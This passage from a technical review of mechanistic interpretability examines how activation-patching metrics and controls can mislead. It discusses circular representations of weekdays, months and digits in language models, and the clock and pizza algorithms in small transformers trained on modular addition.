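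Patching Thursday from another valid prompt into "Two days from Monday is" removes Monday and adds Thursday, so the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. If Wednesday becomes less likely but Saturday doesn't become more likely, the patch has disrupted the old answer without producing the new one. Researchers can see this only if they record the scores of both days.

### What the scores can miss

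**Logit difference.** A logit is a token's score before softmax. For the patch from Monday to Thursday, the logit difference is

LD = logit(Saturday) − logit(Wednesday)

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference more than the other common scores because what a layer adds to the residual stream roughly translates into an addition to the logits. The effect on probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also favours logit difference, and warns that probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

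A logit difference can increase because the new answer's logit rose or because the old answer's logit fell. It also leaves out every other token, so the new answer, Saturday, can have a higher logit than the old one, Wednesday, while the model's top answer is Friday. Engels and colleagues' average logit difference therefore doesn't show how often the model named the target day.

**Normalised recovery.** Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, study how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". They use the formula

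recovery = (LD_patched − LD_original) / (LD_source − LD_original)

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the source prompt's logit difference. Damage can look like partial success. If the original difference is −4 and the source difference is +4, a patch that makes the model indifferent between the two answers scores 0.5, even if it has carried no information across. For their separate count of changed answers, Thavarasa and Sukumar require the two allowed answers to keep at least 30% of the probability between them, which excludes patches that simply wreck the output.

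**Accuracy** is the share of prompts where the model's top answer is right, so it changes only when a different token becomes the top answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies GPT-2 on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Removing one name feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on the prompts where it mattered, compared with a normal difference of 3.71. Yet with fifteen features removed, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

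Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has the same threshold problem. It also depends on the mix of prompt pairs. If the original and source prompts contain the same day, patching the day should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that has no effect is counted as a success. If days are drawn at random and the model always answers correctly, such a patch gets an IIA of one in seven. IIA also treats all wrong answers alike, although an answer one day away from the predicted one suggests something different from a random word.

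**Hellinger distance.** Researchers who move an activation gradually around the circle need to compare whole output distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues sort the output into eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

where the square root applies to each probability separately. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome. Complete confidence in Monday is therefore at distance 1 from complete confidence in Tuesday, and also at distance 1 from complete confidence in Thursday. Any calendar order has to come from the small probabilities that the model leaves on neighbouring days. The eighth category also hides which other words the model favoured.

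Wurgaft and colleagues use a related measure to check whether the outputs along a path resemble the model's ordinary outputs. A path that never changes the output would score very well on this measure, because it would stay at an ordinary output. A steering experiment therefore also has to show that the path reaches its target. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reports the target's probability at the end of the path alongside the measure of naturalness.

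### Controls

A common control is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) similarly compares removing a chosen set of features with removing random sets of the same size. For patching, a random subspace is an easy control to beat because patching it barely changes the activation. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a random plane contains on average only 2/4,096 of the squared difference between two activations. Patching that plane changes the activation by roughly 1/45 as much as patching the whole activation.

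Shifts of equal size make a fairer comparison. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching along a learned direction gave a recovery of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a change of the same length in a random direction. At every layer, Gupta and colleagues use three shifts of equal length: one along the weekday ring, one along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that lies off the ring, and one in a random direction. Most random directions may do very little, so the off-ring shift helps show whether the model can respond to a change of that size.

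Patching the full activation gives a ceiling for the effect of patching the circle. If the full patch has no effect at some layer and token, a failed circle patch there is uninformative. If the full patch works and the circle patch achieves only a small part of its effect, much of the relevant information may lie outside the circle's plane. Engels and colleagues include this control, along with a patch of the top five principal components and one that replaces the whole activation with its average.

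None of those three changes one axis of the circle at a time, which is the most relevant control for deciding between a plane and single directions. Such a control would patch the first axis alone, then the second, and repeat this for several rotated pairs of axes. A separate experiment by Engels and colleagues partly substitutes for it. They place the point at 21 radii and 100 angles and record the model's top answer each time, which covers many combinations of the two coordinates.

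Trained subspaces need further controls, because DAS can succeed by finding a direction that forces the desired output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods for finding single directions on grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are". It scored each method by the change in the log odds of the two answers. In a model with a billion parameters, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66, the first principal component 2.07 and a random direction 0.03. DAS also did well when the task was to produce arbitrary outputs. After an adjustment for this, the probe scored 4.24 and DAS 3.34, and the probe scored higher than DAS in six of the nine models tested.

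Another check is to reuse the subspace on a new case. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a subspace to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", and it reached an IIA of 1.00. But it almost never worked on a new pair of words, so it had not captured a general step that selects the answer.

### Removing one axis from the week

Whether two axes seem to work together also depends on the score. Suppose that later layers simply identify the day, and that day j's score is the dot product of the activation's point (x, y) with day j's point:

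score_j = x·cos(2πj/7) + y·sin(2πj/7)

The model picks the day with the highest score and splits ties evenly. Each day's own score is then 1, and every other day scores less.

| Axes left in place | Average score of the correct day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 100% |
| First only | 0.50 | 29% |
| Second only | 0.50 | 31% |
| Neither | 0.00 | 14% |

With only the first axis, Monday, Tuesday and Sunday all have positive values, and Monday gets the highest score for all three. The other four days have negative values and produce a tie between Thursday and Friday. Monday is always right, and Thursday and Friday are each right half the time, so the expected accuracy is two out of seven.

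With only the second axis, the answers for Wednesday and Saturday are right. Monday lies at zero on that axis, so all seven days tie and its answer is right one time in seven. With neither axis, every day produces the same seven-way tie.

Removing either axis alone lowers the correct day's average score by 0.50, and removing both lowers it by 1.00, so the two effects add exactly. They also add exactly for the difference between any two days' scores.

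The two axes' effects on accuracy don't add. Removing the second axis lowers accuracy by 71 percentage points and removing the first lowers it by 69, a total of 141 before rounding, but removing both lowers it by only 86. By this measure, the plane seems to contribute less than the sum of its axes. Restoration gives the opposite result. With both axes removed, restoring the first adds 14 points and restoring the second adds 16, but restoring both adds 86, far more than the sum.

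The model is the same in both comparisons. Accuracy depends only on which day ranks first, and both axes are usually needed to rank the correct day first. The same is true of any other pair of perpendicular axes. Keeping a single axis at any angle gives 29% accuracy, or 31% if the axis is perpendicular to one of the days' directions. A large drop in accuracy after removing one axis is therefore not evidence that that axis has a special role in the model.

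The sum test avoids this problem by comparing changes in the logits. But the rescaling just before the logits can cause a small departure from addition, so such a departure wouldn't show that later layers combine the two coordinates.

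## Small transformers trained on modular addition

An intervention is easiest to interpret when researchers already know the algorithm the network uses. Modular addition, such as 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12, is one such case because a network that learns only this task is small enough that researchers can run it on every possible input and trace its computation through the weights.

### Adding angles by multiplying coordinates

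Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network memorised these pairs first and began to answer the others correctly only much later, a delayed jump in accuracy called grokking.

The trained network represents each number a as a point on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, a whole number, the point has coordinates cos wa and sin wa, where w = 2πk/113. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle with frequency 1, while numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle with frequency 14, because 8 × 14 = 112, one less than 113.

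The network then combines the two inputs using the trigonometric identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

In the idealised week, the first coordinate of 3 can be calculated from the coordinates of 1 and 2 as 0.62 × (−0.22) − 0.78 × 0.97 = −0.90. Both coordinates of each input are necessary because different numbers can share a cosine. For example, 1 and 6 both have a cosine of 0.62, but adding 2 gives 3 and 1 respectively. Moving round the circle by a fixed amount requires only weighted sums of the old coordinates. If the amount varies, the network has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other.

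The logit for each candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos w(a+b−c) over the frequencies, and each term peaks at the right answer. A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. At frequency 14, the cosine is 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8 and 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, it is −0.990 for the same wrong answer, so adding the two terms separates that answer from the right one.

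Attention does part of the multiplying. The weight an attention head gives to the first number is a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this weight by the cosines and sines it copies. Two of the four heads do this, each for one frequency. The other two mainly amplify the circles, so the MLP computes the products for the remaining frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that the map from MLP neurons to logits depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five key frequencies. Along each direction, cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. They then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss (the average cross-entropy for the right answers).

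| What the ablation leaves in place | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything in the MLP activations except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network without its ten directions does worse than chance. In four more networks with different random starting weights, removing their key frequencies also raised the loss, to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it.

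These ablations are strong evidence that the network depends on the planes. They aren't evidence for particular axes within a plane, because they remove each cosine together with its sine. The weights don't single out particular axes either, since the logits are weighted sums of the ten components. The network's input embedding, the vectors it assigns to the numbers, also contained a circle at a sixth frequency, which was of noticeable size but which later parts of the network hardly used.

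### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and reported a second one that starts from the same circle. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with standard attention and others with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. Constant attention can add the two input vectors but can't multiply them.

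The second algorithm, the pizza, therefore starts from the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the sum's angle. The regions closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza. The MLP then doubles the angle. It needs only absolute values for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons that compute max(0, x) can produce absolute values in pairs. The resulting logit for c is

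|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor makes the pizza algorithm weak when two inputs lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used the two formulas to design tests. In the first, they calculated how a tiny change to each input's vector would affect a logit. The pizza depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the same change to either vector has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. They called the average similarity of the two effects gradient symmetricity. A second score, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza, and higher if it does not. For a third test, they kept only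 the top six principal components of the embedding, which contained three circles.

| Test | Standard attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

When the ablation left only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75.5%. Both networks had answered every pair correctly before the ablation, and both had clean circles in their embeddings, so a plot of the circles could not have distinguished the two networks.

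Transformers trained on modular addition do not always learn circular embeddings. Among those that reached full accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% of one-layer models had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks add.

### Neurons that read one direction each

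For the pizza, Zhong and colleagues mostly established what the MLP computes by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and takes the midpoint's component along one direction in that circle's plane, at an angle φ. It then passes the result on to the logits with an angle of 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral:

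∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

The integral runs once around the circle. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

These transformers complicate the choice between a plane and single directions. Each neuron reads a single direction, as in the separate-axes and one-direction-per-day hypotheses, but together the neurons recover the angle, as in joint reading. The neurons cover every direction in the plane, so no direction is special.

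He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same arrangement in simpler networks that add modulo 23, and described it as a majority vote. Each neuron's contribution to the logits contains the right answer plus errors that depend on the neuron's direction. Most of these errors cancel when the neurons' directions are evenly spread. When an idealised version with squared activations adds a and b, two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5, the logits would peak highest at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10.

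He and colleagues also replaced the neurons' nonlinear function, max(0, x), after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, chance level, with x or x³. Two neurons with opposite input directions have the same output direction, because the output angle is double the input angle and doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn. The part of the function that changes sign with x therefore cancels between them, leaving only the part that is the same for x and −x.

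The formulas also predict what would happen if a researcher removed one axis, though none of these studies reports that experiment. In a pizza network with a single frequency, setting the midpoint's first coordinate to zero would put every midpoint at 90 or 270 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 180 degrees, so the network would give the same answer for every pair of inputs. In a clock network with the first coordinate of both inputs set to zero, the identities leave only −sin wa · sin wb, which points to 0 or 180 degrees. Addition would fail in both networks, so a large drop in accuracy would not show whether a network had multiplied the coordinates or read the plane through many separate directions.

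### A later comparison of hundreds of networks

The clock and pizza algorithms are less distinct than they seemed in 2023. Yip and colleagues found that the complete logits of their constant-attention network fit the clock formula better (R² of 0.98) than the pizza formula (0.86). Most neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency, and this extra term helped for inputs on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak.

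Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that standard and constant attention lead to the same algorithm. They treated all the neurons with the same frequency as one object and compared hundreds of trained networks. Their starting point is that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the nonlinear function, is approximately

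cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ equals φ₂ for every neuron in the group, the neurons' inputs depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, and they fill a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the neurons' inputs depend on all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which form a torus. Neither case produces the clock algorithm's circle, on which each point represents a sum.

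Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network downloaded from Zhong's group. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. A network that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of their sum, needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance. Across the trained networks, the neurons' angles had very similar distributions under the two kinds of attention used in clock and pizza networks. The distance between these two distributions was 0.03 on a standard measure, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the distributions for the side-by-side networks.

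This is better evidence than a plot of the embedding because it concerns the input the neurons receive, but it doesn't quite establish that the algorithms are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with standard attention a few first-layer neurons already respond to a + b, and that gradient symmetricity still separates the two kinds of network clearly, though not in every case. The clock and the pizza are probably best seen as two ends of a range defined by how much of the multiplication attention does before the MLP.

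### A value that probes find but later positions do not read

A different arithmetic task gives a clearer case of a network that represents a quantity without using it as one would expect. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers with ten layers to extract one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit's position is D, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

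⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests three steps: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it and round down, then take the remainder. At the token for D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the quotient. These results seemed to confirm the three steps, but probes could also recover much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights.

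Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for D. They replaced only what attention reads from that token with values from a donor prompt. The quotient depends on N, B and D, so if the output positions used it, changing any of the three in the donor should change the answer. When the donor differed only in N, or only in B, the networks kept their original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they switched to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore took the digit's position from that token and did not use the quotient that the probes had found there.

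Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when attention from the output positions to the token for D was blocked from layer 4 onwards, but fell to 35.06% when the block began at layer 1. Yet the probes recovered the quotient best after those early layers.

The conclusion applies only to this route. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the networks may compute a quotient there. The task doesn't involve a circle, but the same design would suit a circular representation. Researchers would change each input that a supposed intermediate value depends on and check whether the patch carries every change across.

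### What carries over to pretrained language models

The same mathematics applies to language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. Any model that adds two varying angles has to combine both coordinates of each angle nonlinearly, so finding periodic features is not enough to show that a model performs this addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then checks whether the model's internal signals match the addition identities.

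Whether a researcher finds a circle can also depend on how the numbers are ordered. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies when the numbers are listed as successive powers of a suitable base, although they appear to use nearly every frequency in the usual order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list modulo 6, counting from zero. A researcher who tests only the usual order could therefore wrongly conclude that a model uses no circle.

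Identifying the algorithm is harder in a pretrained model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that such models use the clock algorithm. Its main evidence is that activations at the last token fit a helix for a + b, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line. But the pizza algorithm also produces a point at the angle w(a+b), so this fit is evidence that the model represents the sum, not that it used the clock to compute it.

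The small networks are also easier to analyze than pretrained language models. Nanda and colleagues could multiply the MLP's output weights by the final matrix to get each neuron's effect on every answer, because no layers came between them. They could also test every pair of inputs. Training had removed almost everything unrelated to the task, which is why ablating the other frequencies improved the loss. A pretrained model uses the same activations for many purposes, and its weekday circle may come from the statistics of text.

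The periods of the circles may also differ between these small networks and language models. We would expect a network that only adds modulo 113 to learn circles that close after 113 steps. A language model also has to add ordinary numbers, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12.

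## Replacing the circle in pretrained models

The weights of a pretrained model are much harder to trace, so researchers usually test its circles by overwriting them and seeing whether the answer changes. Engels and colleagues did this with the circles for days of the week and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They believed they were the first to find a circular representation of a concept that affects a language model's output.

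### The two calendar tasks

The 49 weekday prompts combine seven days with seven durations and have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The 144 month prompts have the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". An answer counts as correct if the right day or month has the highest logit among the valid answers.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
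|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 is only guessing, so there would be no calculation for an intervention on its circles to redirect. The two larger models also failed when the same sums appeared in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Feucht and colleagues later found the same failure in Llama-3.1-8B.

The weekday scores depend on the model version and the wording. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost the same 49 prompts and reports 86% for Llama and 59% for Mistral, compared with 59% and 63% in the table. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?", it answered 92% of the weekday questions and 82% of the month questions correctly.

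The two models also make different mistakes. In Engels and colleagues' full list of wrong answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 weekday errors are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month errors are one month too early. Mistral failed every prompt that asked for seven days. A rotation that stops slightly short would produce such errors, although other methods of counting could too. All 20 of Llama's wrong weekday answers are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a tendency to give those answers than a small error in an angle. These failures matter for the interventions because Engels and colleagues patched all 49 weekday prompts, including those the model got wrong.

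### Writing a new day into the plane

The circular probe P, trained on the top five principal components, finds the plane and shows which point stands for which day. The next step is to put a different day there. The paper prints this operation as

h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − h̄)

where h̄ is the average activation at the day's token over all prompts, W extracts the five components, and c = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) is the ideal point for the target day k. Nobody could compute this as printed, because c has two entries and h̄ has 4,096. The operation that the text describes is

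h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWh̄)

PWh̄ is the average activation's position in the plane, so the bracketed term is the move from there to the target day. The pseudoinverse P⁺ converts that move into the smallest change in the five components that would produce it, and Wᵀ converts this into a change to the full activation. Applying the probe to h* cancels the average's position and gives exactly c.

The new activation depends only on the target day's label, not on an activation from another run, so it is the same for every prompt with that target day. The averaging also removes any information about the duration, which comes earlier in the prompt, from this token's activation. Engels and colleagues note that much of the straight-line structure in their plots of this token comes from the duration. After the replacement, later layers have to get the duration from the duration's own token.

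Each weekday prompt received the six other days in turn, which makes 49 × 6 = 294 patches. Each month prompt received the eleven other months, which makes 1,584. (The paper describes these as other values of the duration, but the intervention changes the day or month.)

### The three baselines and the layer profile

The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the target answer, averaged over all patches. If Thursday replaces Monday in "Two days from Monday is", the difference for that patch is logit(Wednesday) − logit(Saturday). Lower scores are better, unlike with the logit difference defined earlier.

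The patches include every ordered pair of days, which fixes three reference points on this scale. Let D be the average score with no patch.

| Effect of the patch | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | D |
| The original day disappears and no new day replaces it | 0 |
| The model behaves as if the prompt contained the new day | −D |

The value is zero because a model that has lost information about the day gives the same logits for every starting day, so the effects of patching from Monday to Thursday and from Thursday to Monday cancel. These values apply to early layers, before that information has reached other token positions.

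Engels and colleagues compared the circle replacement with three other interventions at the same token:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from the target prompt
- replacing the top five principal components with those from the target prompt and leaving the rest unchanged
- replacing the whole activation with its average

Engels and colleagues found that replacing the circle in the early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. It usually had a larger effect than replacing the five components. The result was clearest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

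Engels and colleagues supported this account of the route with a separate experiment, in which they patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP on 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in the day or only in the duration. The MLPs mattered at the tokens for the day and the duration. A few attention heads then carried information to the last token, where further MLPs processed it.

These results are good evidence that the plane is close to sufficient in early layers. The plane's two coordinates, with no other information about the day present, shift the answer's logits almost as much as the full activation does. This rules out the hypothesis that the circle is unused at this step, but none of the other three hypotheses.

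### Why the plane beat five principal components

Replacing the plane had a larger effect than replacing five components, even though the plane lies inside the space those components span. This is probably because the circle replacement averages out the rest of the activation, while the five-component patch leaves it in place, where it may still carry the original day.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 60% of the day's effect on the answer comes from the plane, 10% from the rest of the five-component space and 30% from outside that space, that these effects add, and that the score without a patch is 1.

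| Part replaced with the new day | Rest of the activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Averaged | −0.6 |
| Plane | Unchanged | −0.2 |
| Five components | Averaged | −0.7 |
| Five components | Unchanged | −0.4 |
| Whole activation | None left | −1.0 |

The five components do better than the plane when the rest is treated the same way. The plane looks better in the paper because the paper compares the first row with the fourth, which treat the rest differently. The plane's advantage in that comparison is therefore not evidence that the circle is a more natural unit than the five-component space. To show that, Engels and colleagues would have needed the second or third row as well.

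The weaker result for five components suggests that something outside them also encodes the day and that later layers respond to it. Averaging out the rest removes this interference, but the experiment then tests only whether the circle is sufficient, not whether it is necessary.

Engels and colleagues also did not change one axis of the plane at a time. According to a summary of their work on the website of the Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), where some of them are based, erasing the full circle harmed performance far more than erasing any one-dimensional component of it. The paper contains no such experiment, so this report follows the paper.

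In their ICLR presentation, Engels and colleagues summarize their interventions as "the circle is causal", and the results support this. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". To support that, they would also have to show that no smaller part of the plane has a separate function.

### A plane found without the task

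A probe trained on 49 prompts might pick up peculiarities of those prompts. To check this, Engels and colleagues used a plane they had found by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Mistral's layer 8 activations for ordinary text. They projected the activations from the weekday task onto this plane, where the days formed a circle, and trained a second circular probe there.

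At layer 8, the probe fitted to the task gave an average score of −2.58. The SAE probe, whose plane comes from ordinary text, gave −2.01, or 78% of that effect. The main result is therefore unlikely to come only from fitting the probe to a small set of prompts.

The difference was much larger when Engels and colleagues used the same two probes, both trained at layer 8, to intervene at layer 6. The ordinary probe scored 0.029 and the SAE probe −2.32. A score so close to zero would be expected if the intervention had removed the original day without putting a new one in its place. The averaging removes the original day whether or not the new point lands in a plane that later layers use, so only a negative score, and not a fall from a positive score to zero, shows that the new day took effect.

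Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "truer" feature, or at least a more robust one. A more modest explanation is that the ordinary probe could combine five components in whatever way best fitted the prompts at layer 8, and some of those combinations meant something else at layer 6, while the SAE probe could use only the two dimensions of its plane.

### Points away from the circle

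All of these patches place the activation at one of seven points. To test the rest of the plane, Engels and colleagues used the grid of radii and angles mentioned earlier at layer 5, out to twice the normal radius, for durations of two, three, four and five days. They mapped the model's top answers across the grid and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

The maps are the paper's best evidence that both dimensions matter. If later layers used only one direction, the answers would form parallel stripes, because moving at right angles to that direction would not change the answer. Wedge-shaped regions, where the answer depends on the angle, require both coordinates.

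However, later layers could produce such slices without calculating an angle. Suppose seven detectors each measure the activation's component along their own day's direction, and the model picks the day with the largest value. Doubling the radius doubles all seven values, so the model picks the same day and the map still shows slices. The maps are evidence against detectors with a fixed threshold, though. A detector that needed a value of at least 0.8, for example, could not respond to any point within 0.8 of the centre.

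The maps also show only the day with the highest logit, so a gradual change in the logits would produce the same boundary between two slices as a sudden one.

### A circle for the answer

The interventions concern the day in the question. Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle representing the day in the answer, at the last token. They saw no obvious circle in the top principal components, but suspected that the starting day and the duration were obscuring one.

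They therefore used regression to remove what those two inputs could explain separately. For Mistral's layer 25 activations, the regression had 14 indicator variables, one for each starting day and one for each duration. They subtracted its prediction from every activation and ran principal component analysis on what was left. The seven answers formed a very clear circle in the top two components.

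The method works because of a property of the cosine. The regression can remove any function of the starting day a plus any function of the duration b. The answer's first coordinate is cos(2π(a + b)/7), and for any fixed starting day it adds up to zero over the seven durations:

Σ_b cos(2π(a + b)/7) = 0

The same is true for any fixed duration and for the sine. The regression therefore removes none of the answer's circle. This also means that the circle can't be the sum of one circle for the starting day and another for the duration. By layer 25, the model has combined the two inputs nonlinearly.

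Engels and colleagues then repeated the regression with more explanatory functions. In Mistral, the answer's circle accounted for a growing share of the activation between layers 17 and 29. On both tasks, the answer appeared at the last token around layers 20 to 25.

To find out whether attention or the MLPs computed the answer, Engels and colleagues applied the regression to the outputs of the most influential attention heads. In a typical earlier head, in layer 15 on the weekdays task, the starting day and duration explained 94% of the variance in the output, and adding the answer raised this to 95%. They concluded that heads before layer 25 do not compute the answer, which leaves the MLPs. Their figures contain exceptions, such as a layer 19 head on the months task, where adding the answer raised the explained variance from 40% to 66%. This head could be passing on an answer that an earlier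 MLP had started to compute.

They suggest that late MLPs may use the clock or pizza algorithm, but the regression does not test this. They also did not intervene on the answer's circle, which could also come from language statistics.

### Turning one digit of a number

Studies of numbers extend these tests to several circles at once. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from models' arithmetic mistakes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, wrong answers such as 633 or 823 are more common than numerically closer ones such as 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

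Levy and Geva suspected that the model represents each digit separately. They trained a circular probe for each digit position on 1,800 numbers, with ten evenly spaced points for the digits 0 to 9, and tested the probes on 200 other numbers. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The same kind of probe for base-5 digits reached 67% and 72%. In the other small bases they tried, up to base 14, no probe exceeded 16%. A single circular probe with 2,000 points, one for each number, almost never gave the right number.

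The other bases are a useful control. A linear map from 4,096 entries can fit 1,800 training numbers in any base, so only the accuracy on new numbers is informative. That accuracy was high mainly in base 10.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it answers with 375. At the number's token in layer 3, they flipped the sign of both coordinates on one digit's circle. This half turn adds 5 to the digit modulo 10, so applying it to the tens digit of 375 should change the 7 to 2 and the answer to 325.

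They also multiplied the reversed coordinates by 19, to outweigh any other copies of the number in the model. This was the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. They then tested every number from 0 to 999, one digit at a time.

| Digit turned | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

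Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended result 0.1% of the time. Levy and Geva also tried a single direction that represents the whole number, which succeeded in less than 1% of cases. They adapted this method from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). The goal there was only to make the model output a larger number, and moving activations along such a direction in layers 14 to 19 did so 73% of the time. A single direction seems able to raise a number but not precise enough to set it to a specific value.

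The "close" results are harder to interpret. Levy and Geva define a close answer as one that differs from the intended number by less than one in the turned digit. For the units digit, only exact answers would meet that definition, so the close and exact rates should match, but they are 50% and 15%. Their example suggests that they also counted errors of exactly one. On that reading, a random number would be close about 19% of the time for the hundreds digit, so the 47% is less impressive than a comparison with the 0.1% baseline suggests.

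The exact results are convincing evidence that the digit circles affect the output, but changing the circles gives only weak control over it. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have secondary representations, or that some information may leave the token before layer 3. How each study treated the rest of the activation probably matters too. Engels and colleagues averaged it out and came close to the full effect, while Levy and Geva left it in place and, even with a factor of 19, got the exact number at most 15% of the time. The tasks and scores also differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but it fits the idea that models keep more than one copy of a value.

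A half turn reverses the activation's component along every direction in the plane. The experiment therefore tests each digit's plane as a whole and can't single out any pair of axes within it.

### Patching a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) tests several number circles together. The experiments use three open models with six to eight billion parameters and sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

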